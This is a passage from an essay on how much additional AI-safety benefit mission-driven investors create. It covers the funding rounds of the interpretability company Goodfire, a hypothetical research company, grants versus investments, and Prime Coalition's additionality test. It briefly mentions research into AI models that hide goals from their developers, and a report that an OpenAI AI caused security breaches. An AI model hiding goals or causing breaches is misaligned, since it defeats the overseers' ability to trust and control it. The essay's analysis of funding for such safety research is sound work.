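| Subtract what the later funders' money would have done elsewhere | 12.6 million |
| Allow for a 21% chance that another organisation would have achieved the same | 10 million |
| Allow for a 10% chance that the test succeeds | 1 million |
| Count only the 30% that depends on the fund | 300,000 |

The fund achieves 0.3 units per dollar, so it would have done more good by giving the money to those charities. If it had skipped both comparisons with the counterfactual and claimed half the impact because it supplied half the round, it would have reported 700,000 units.

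The first four rows of the table estimate V. The last row covers what the investor adds, which the round formula splits into two cases. Adding later capital gives

additional benefit = (1 − p) × V + p × (D + C).

D is still the benefit of improving a round that would have closed anyway. C is the benefit of making the next round more likely. If an investor raises the chance of a Series A by 10 percentage points, and 30 points of the company's benefit depend on that Series A, then C is 0.1 × 30 = 3. The first term has no C because V already includes the company's chances in later rounds. The examples below assume that any money the investor displaces goes to something unrelated to AI.

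Harris divides the benefit by the full $1 million, which is right for a grant. An investor may get her money back, so she should divide by her net cost, which is the amount she invests plus the cost of her time, minus the value of what she expects to receive. The grant equivalent measures this net cost against market prices, but she also has to account for how long she waits for any return.

Suppose she invests $1 million and expects to have $3 million in eight years, a return of about 15% a year, which she could also earn elsewhere at the same risk. If the money would otherwise have stayed in other investments, she gives up only her time. If she would have donated it this year, she gives up $1 million in grants now for $3 million in eight years. If a dollar donated then does a quarter as much good as a dollar donated now, the $3 million is worth $750,000 in today's grants, and her net cost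 is $250,000. She breaks even if the later dollar does a third as much good. If she expects the crucial years for AI safety to be over before she can sell her shares, she would estimate a net cost close to the full $1 million.

### Goodfire's funding rounds

Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded the interpretability company Goodfire in June 2024 and announced a $7 million seed round two months later. Lightspeed Venture Partners led the round, according to Deng (2024), *Goodfire raises $7M seed*. The other investors were Juniper Ventures, Mythos Ventures, Menlo Ventures, Work-Bench, Bluebirds Capital, South Park Commons and several angels. Juniper is clearly mission-driven. Its founding managing partner writes in his MATS profile that he has "turned to investing in AI Safety". Mythos's motives are less clear from public sources.

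The round would very probably have closed without Juniper. Lightspeed's partner gave a commercial reason for investing, saying that developers would build on Goodfire's tools. Work-Bench, an ordinary venture firm, had known Ho for more than six years and had backed his previous company, RippleMatch. According to Work-Bench's *Goodfire Raises $150M Series B to Advance the Frontier of AI Interpretability*, a member of its team was sketching ideas on a whiteboard with Ho in the earliest days. McGrath had founded the team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of models. Ordinary investors also funded this kind of research from less prominent founders. Contrary Research reports that Tilde, a rival that also started in 2024, raised $8 million from Khosla Ventures.

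But nobody has published the order in which the seed investors committed, and p depends heavily on it. If Lightspeed had signed before Juniper heard of the company, p was close to 1. If Juniper committed first and introduced the founders to Lightspeed, Juniper may have mattered a good deal. The cheque sizes, the terms and the offers Goodfire turned down are also private. Even the list of investors leaves out Halcyon Futures, which invested in the round according to Mike McCormick.

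Some mission-driven money reached the founders before the seed round, including the Halcyon career grant that McCormick describes. An unsigned Extruct AI profile lists Goodfire among Juniper's pre-seed investments, but neither Goodfire nor Juniper has confirmed this. Contrary Research puts Goodfire's total funding as of August 2025 at $57.2 million, which is $200,000 more than the seed and Series A rounds together. The difference could be an earlier cheque or a rounding error.

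In December 2023, Eric Ho wrote in *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas* that he had left RippleMatch because of catastrophic risk from AI and would start an organisation in the new year. He expected a company to grow much faster on venture capital than on donations, so seed investors didn't need to persuade him to start one. His post doesn't show whether he would have quit without Halcyon. McGrath left Google in March 2024 and joined South Park Commons, a community for people deciding what to build, because he wanted to start a company that made interpretability useful. Without Ho, he might have built something similar with other co-founders.

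In April 2025, Menlo led Goodfire's $50 million Series A at a $200 million valuation. *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* also names Lightspeed, Anthropic, B Capital and several others as investors, but not Juniper or Mythos. Dario Amodei explained Anthropic's investment by calling interpretability one of the best bets for making AI models understandable and steerable. Anthropic could also use better interpretability tools in its own products, so its investment was only partly mission-driven.

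Anthropic's influence is hard to separate from Menlo's. Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire's $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025) explains that Menlo's seed investment in Goodfire came from the Anthology Fund, which it runs with Anthropic. The Series A was also Anthropic's first direct investment in another company, which may have impressed other investors. Menlo would probably still have led the Series A if Anthropic had only skipped that round, but Goodfire might have had a different lead investor if Anthropic had never worked with Menlo.

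The Series B in February 2026 is the easiest round to judge. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* reports that B Capital led the $150 million round at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Juniper invested alongside DFJ Growth, Salesforce Ventures, Eric Schmidt and most of the earlier backers. At that price, $1 million buys less than 0.1% of the company, and any of the larger funds could have supplied it.

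The ranges below are judgments based on this evidence. In each row, 100 points stands for the safety benefit that depended on that step. The first row uses the formula for persuading a founder, with f in place of p.

| Investor to imagine away | Chance it would have happened anyway | D + C | Additional benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halcyon, career grant | 0.6–0.9 | | 10–40 |
| Juniper, seed | 0.93–0.99 | 0–3 | 1–10 |
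| Juniper, Mythos and Halcyon together, seed | 0.85–0.97 | 0–5 | 3–19 |
| Anthropic, Series A | 0.9–0.98 | 1–8 | 3–17 |
| Juniper, Series B | 0.995 or more | 0–0.5 | 0–1 |

C is low for Juniper at seed because Lightspeed and Menlo were already in the round and could vouch for Goodfire to later investors. Isik's finding that impact funds attract later capital at seed comes from comparing companies by who backed them first, so it doesn't apply well to a round that an ordinary fund led.

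These percentages could still amount to a lot of safety if Goodfire's V is large. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that will independently assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The headline and summary of The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* report that OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches.

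Other evidence points to a lower V. Anthropic has its own interpretability team, and Tilde released a comparable tool a week before Goodfire's first product. Some of Goodfire's best-known work, such as finding new biological signs of Alzheimer's disease, is valuable but has little to do with AI risk. Its method for halving a model's hallucinations makes the model safer to rely on and easier to sell. Contrary Research also cites Neel Nanda, a researcher who doubts that interpretability alone can reliably catch a deceptive model.

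Goodfire's early backers have large paper gains. If the $200 million valuation included the new money, $1 million invested at Series A was worth about $5.5 million by the Series B. A sale at $5 billion would multiply that again. These gains don't show that any investor was additional, and the ordinary funds made them too. But because of them, backing Goodfire probably cost Juniper nothing, so even a one-point benefit could have been worthwhile.

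### A research company without customers

Three little-known researchers want to find out whether an AI model has learned to hide a goal from its developers. They plan to publish everything, and they have a vague idea of selling audits later. They are looking for $2 million, and a mission-driven investor is willing to lead the round with $1 million.

Counting only ordinary funds, p for this company is perhaps 0.05 to 0.3. Her own p is higher because another mission-driven investor might also step in. V here is net of the good that the other $1 million would have done elsewhere.

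| Input | Low | Middle | High | Points per $1 million of net cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 2 | 20 | 60 | 2.5 to 53 |
| p | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 23 to 11.5 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 4 | 18 to 19 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 5 | 18 to 20 |
| Net cost | $0.5m | $0.8m | $1m | 29 to 15 |

With every input at its middle value, the investment adds 14.6 points at a net cost of $800,000, or about 18 points per $1 million. The last column shows how the result changes when one input moves from low to high and the others stay in the middle. The result would be 0.8 points per $1 million if every input took its least favourable value, and 110 if every input took its most favourable value. Errors rarely all go the same way, but reporting only the figure of 18 would leave out most of the investor's uncertainty.

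The result is most sensitive to V, so she should spend her first few days on the research, perhaps by paying an independent expert to look for flaws in the method. She should also use the average of the possible values of V, which may differ from the middle one. If 2, 20 and 60 are equally likely, the average is 27 and the result rises to 25 points per $1 million. A chance of harm lowers the average. Suppose there is an 80% chance that V is 20 and a 20% chance that it is −30 because the research mostly helps developers build more capable models. The average is then 10, and the result falls to 9.5 points.

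In a popular round like Goodfire's, p matters much more. As p rises from 0.95 to 0.99, the first term of the formula shrinks fivefold, from 5% of V to 1%. A small error in p could therefore distort an investor's estimate of her own effect more than a twofold error in V would.

### Whether a grant would do more

In *Donating effectively is usually better than Impact Investing*, Hauke Hillebrandt and John Halstead argue that most people who want to do good should donate rather than make impact investments. They point out that an impact investor has to find a company that both makes money and does good, when most attempts at either fail. She also has to make a difference to that company. If she wants a market return, she will probably displace an ordinary investor, and if she accepts less, she may displace another impact investor and lose money that she could have donated. They therefore think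 it is usually better to seek profit with investments and impact with donations.

Founders Pledge's *Impact investing report* (2018), summarising earlier work, gives four conditions under which investing may still be worthwhile. The problem should be important but neglected by other investors, and the company should be a startup. The investor should be willing to give up some return and should know better than others which companies are promising.

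An investor in the research company could meet all four conditions. Juniper's investment in Goodfire's Series B met at most the second condition, unless Juniper knew something that B Capital didn't.

Hillebrandt and Halstead's main numerical comparison concerns Acumen, the impact investor that backed the Mumbai ambulance service. Acumen reported that it had invested $22.1 million in energy companies that had kept 6.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide out of the air, and that it expected to get all its money back. Hillebrandt and Halstead assumed it would reinvest the money once, with the same result. They estimated that good climate charities avert a tonne for between $0.10 and $10, and used $1 in the comparison. The last column of the table applies their cautious figure to the same calculation.

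| Use of $22.1 million | Tonnes averted at $1 a tonne | Tonnes averted at $10 a tonne |
|---|---|---|
| Acumen invests it twice | 12.8 million | 12.8 million |
| Donate it now | 22 million | 2.2 million |
| Invest it at 5% for ten years, then donate | 35 million | 3.5 million |

At $1 a tonne, both kinds of donation are more effective than Acumen, but less than three times as effective. At $10 a tonne, Acumen is much more effective. Hillebrandt and Halstead still prefer donating at $10 because they expect Acumen's true effect to be at most a tenth of the reported figure. Acumen counted everything its companies achieved instead of what its own money added, and it left out roughly $13.5 million in staff costs. Both criticisms are fair, but the factor of ten is a guess, and their claim that donating is probably more than ten times as effective depends on it and on the charities' estimated cost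 per tonne.

Acumen's later results show that investing has a cost even when the money comes back. ImpactAlpha's *Seven lessons from Acumen's two decades of 'patient capital' investing* reports that Acumen has invested $115 million since 2001, recovered $36.8 million and values what it still holds at $68.6 million. That is a loss of about $10 million, but if the average dollar was invested for ten years and could have earned 5% a year elsewhere, Acumen has about $82 million less than it would have had.

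Grants can displace other money too. If a donor fills a charity's budget, the next donor gives elsewhere. Hillebrandt and Halstead accept this but think the problem is smaller for grants, because nobody makes a profit by funding a charity and a careful donor can choose charities that still need money. In AI safety, displacing a donor also loses less impact than displacing a venture fund, which is much less likely to spend its money on safety. Suppose a $1 million grant produces 10 points, and there is a 50% chance that a foundation would otherwise have made it. If the displaced foundation makes another safety grant worth 8 points, the donor's expected effect falls only from 10 points to 9.

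They also expect nonprofits to do better with research and policy, because everyone benefits from these and a company can't charge everyone who benefits. This counts against investing in the research company. If its founders are going to publish all their findings and never sell audits, the investor could instead give the same $1 million to a nonprofit they set up. She would give up any return, but no later shareholder could push the researchers towards more profitable work. Buying shares makes more sense if customers would give the founders useful feedback, since a nonprofit's donors often can't tell whether its work is good.

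Whether an investment in a popular company does more good than the alternative can depend on where the money comes from. Suppose $500,000 in such a company adds 1 point and earns a market return. If the investor moves the money out of an index fund, she adds the point at no financial cost. If she would otherwise have given the money to grants this year, her net cost is $125,000 under the earlier assumptions about waiting. Grants at 10 points per $1 million would have turned that $125,000 into 1.25 points, so she does slightly less good by investing. At the middle values, the research company adds 14.6 points, compared with 8 for the same grants, but it does slightly worse than the grants if there is a 20% chance of serious harm.

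Dividing benefit by net cost becomes misleading when the cost is very small. One point for $10,000 is equivalent to 100 points per $1 million, ten times better than the grants, but it is still only one point, and an investor can't put another $1 million into the same opportunity. A safer measure is the additional benefit minus what the net cost would have achieved as a grant.

### What to ask before investing

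The investor can learn a good deal about p before she commits, though everyone she asks has a reason to shade the answer.

| Question | How the answer could mislead | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What other offers do you have? | Founders may exaggerate interest to hurry her, or hide it if they know she funds only neglected companies | Written offers, with amounts and dates |
| Who has already committed? | Some promises depend on somebody else leading | The order of signatures |
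| What will you do if I say no? | "We'll carry on anyway" makes founders look determined | Months of cash left, and what they did after earlier refusals |
| Why did other funds decline? | Funds give polite reasons, such as "too early", and founders repeat the kindest ones | Calls to two or three of those funds |
| Will your current investors cover the gap? | They have reason to hold back while a new investor might pay | What they did in the company's last difficult round |

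She should ask these questions before the founders know which answers would make her invest. Ordinary investors like to hear that a round is nearly full, but founders will soon learn to tell an investor who cares about additionality that it is far from full. Documents from before they met her are therefore more reliable than anything they write for her.

The founders may also be honestly wrong. After forty refusals, a founder may believe that the company is finished a week before a fund makes an offer. It helps to ask how many investors they pitched, how many asked for a second meeting, and whether any fund named a result that would change its mind. A conditional refusal ("we would invest if a bank bought it") suggests that the round could close later without the mission-driven investor, so her investment might spare the company a six-month delay rather than keep it from failing.

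Her own hopes are another source of bias. After weeks of research, she will probably want to invest, and a low p gives her an excuse to. She could write down a range for p before the final decision and ask a colleague who doesn't like the company to do the same. If the colleague says 0.8 and she says 0.2, their answers for the research company differ by a factor of about three, and they should find out why they disagree before she invests.

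### Prime Coalition's test

Prime Coalition, an American nonprofit that invests philanthropic money in climate companies, has a procedure for answering such questions. Its *Additionality in theory and practice* traces the idea to American tax law. A private foundation can count some investments towards the grants it must make each year, provided it would not have made them "but for" its charitable purpose. Under Prime's stricter version, a company must be able to avert at least half a billion tonnes of greenhouse gases by 2050, be unlikely to raise enough suitable money from conventional investors, and have a workable business model. Different people judge each criterion, so enthusiasm about a company's impact is less likely to affect the judgment of whether it needs Prime's money.

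A committee of conventional investors advises on whether the company needs the money. Its members approve investments at their own firms, know the industry and usually invest at the next stage. They first consider whether funds like theirs would invest and, if not, whether the obstacle is the team, the wait for returns, regulation or something else. They then consider whether any willing investors would do harm, for instance by rushing the company or making it neglect its climate goals. The first question corresponds roughly to p and the second to D.

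Prime also asks how long the company has been fundraising, how many investors it has approached and what they said. It asks whether the company would struggle to raise even 20% of the round without Prime, whether it would miss its own deadline and what would happen then, and whether anyone else is willing to lead. A fund for AI safety startups could copy nearly all of this with a committee of Series A investors in AI and security.

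Prime is also unusual because it checked its committee's forecasts. Of the 103 companies the committee has considered, Prime followed 68 that it didn't fund and recorded whether they completed a round within six months. The counts below follow from its published percentages.

| Committee's forecast | Raised money | Didn't raise money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely to raise without Prime | 9 | 45 | 54 |
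| Likely to raise without Prime | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| Total | 18 | 50 | 68 |

Prime reports that the committee was right 78% of the time, which is only slightly better than the 74% (50 of 68) it would have scored by predicting failure for every company. But of the companies that the committee thought would struggle, 17% raised money, compared with 64% of the others. So the committee could tell a p of roughly 0.2 from one of roughly 0.6, although the second figure comes from only 14 companies.

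The six-month cutoff is short, so a company that closed its round in the eighth month counts as a correct forecast of failure, even though Prime's money would only have saved it a few months. Prime's refusal may also have put off other investors, which would make the committee look more accurate than it was. A company can also pass the additionality test because the only other money available would come with harmful terms. If it then accepts that money, the forecast counts as wrong when it may have been right. None of the 68 companies received Prime's money, so the results can't show what would have happened without it to companies that did.

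Committee members who invest at Series A benefit if a charity pays for the risky stage first, so they have some reason to say that their funds would never invest at seed. Prime could test such claims by asking members to write down, before they discuss a company, the price at which they would invest today. For AI safety startups, a fund would also have to replace members often, because a partner who in 2024 rejected every company that protects AI agents may have been competing to fund them in 2026. Prime makes the same point about climate investors and treats each assessment as valid only for the time it was made.
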